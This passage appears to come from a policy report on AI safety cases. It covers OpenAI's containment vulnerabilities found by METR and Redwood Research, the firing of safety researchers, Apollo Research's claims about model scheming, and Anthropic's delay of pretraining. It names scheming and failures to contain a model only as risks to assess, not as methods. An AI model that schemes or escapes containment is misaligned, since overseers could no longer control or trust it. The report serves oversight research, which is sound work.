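Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. OpenAI has let some outsiders look for problems. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October with additional safeguards. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. In an assurance case, these vulnerabilities would be defeaters of the claim that the system could contain a model.

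The independence of OpenAI's own staff came into dispute in the same month, after the company had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly and to work with outside experts. OpenAI replied, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The two public statements don't settle who is right. But a written dissent is useful only if its author feels free to be critical, so OpenAI's guidelines depend on authors trusting that they can be.

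OpenAI also said that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. In November Apollo Research argued that every safety case must make four claims about a model's tendency to scheme, and that evaluators can verify them only with deep and lasting access inside the company. An assessor who stays through training could see which versions the company discarded and what it changed before the tests came out well, which three weeks of testing the finished model would not show. This would help with the problem of repeated attempts, provided the assessor is allowed to publish unwelcome findings.

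### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest part of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to this work from teams that make its models more capable. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

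OpenAI's testers found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, whereas Anthropic acted before it had a model to test. That is a sensible time to deal with theft, because auditing the finished model would not prevent it. The delay could also help competitors gain on Anthropic. Amodei says in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

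A delay gives people time to produce evidence that a model will be safe, but it isn't evidence itself. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to judge its own work. He also called for laws requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and barring developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He wants evaluators inside AI companies to have the same kind of access as employees.

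Anthropic says it has also postponed some product launches and the full internal use of an advanced model while it did more testing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones.

Rapid AI progress makes any safety case harder to maintain. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the speedup to help from AI. An argument that a model is unable to do something dangerous may then become outdated in half the time, while reviewers need as long as before to check it. Peter Neumann had the same worry about proofs in the days of the Orange Book.
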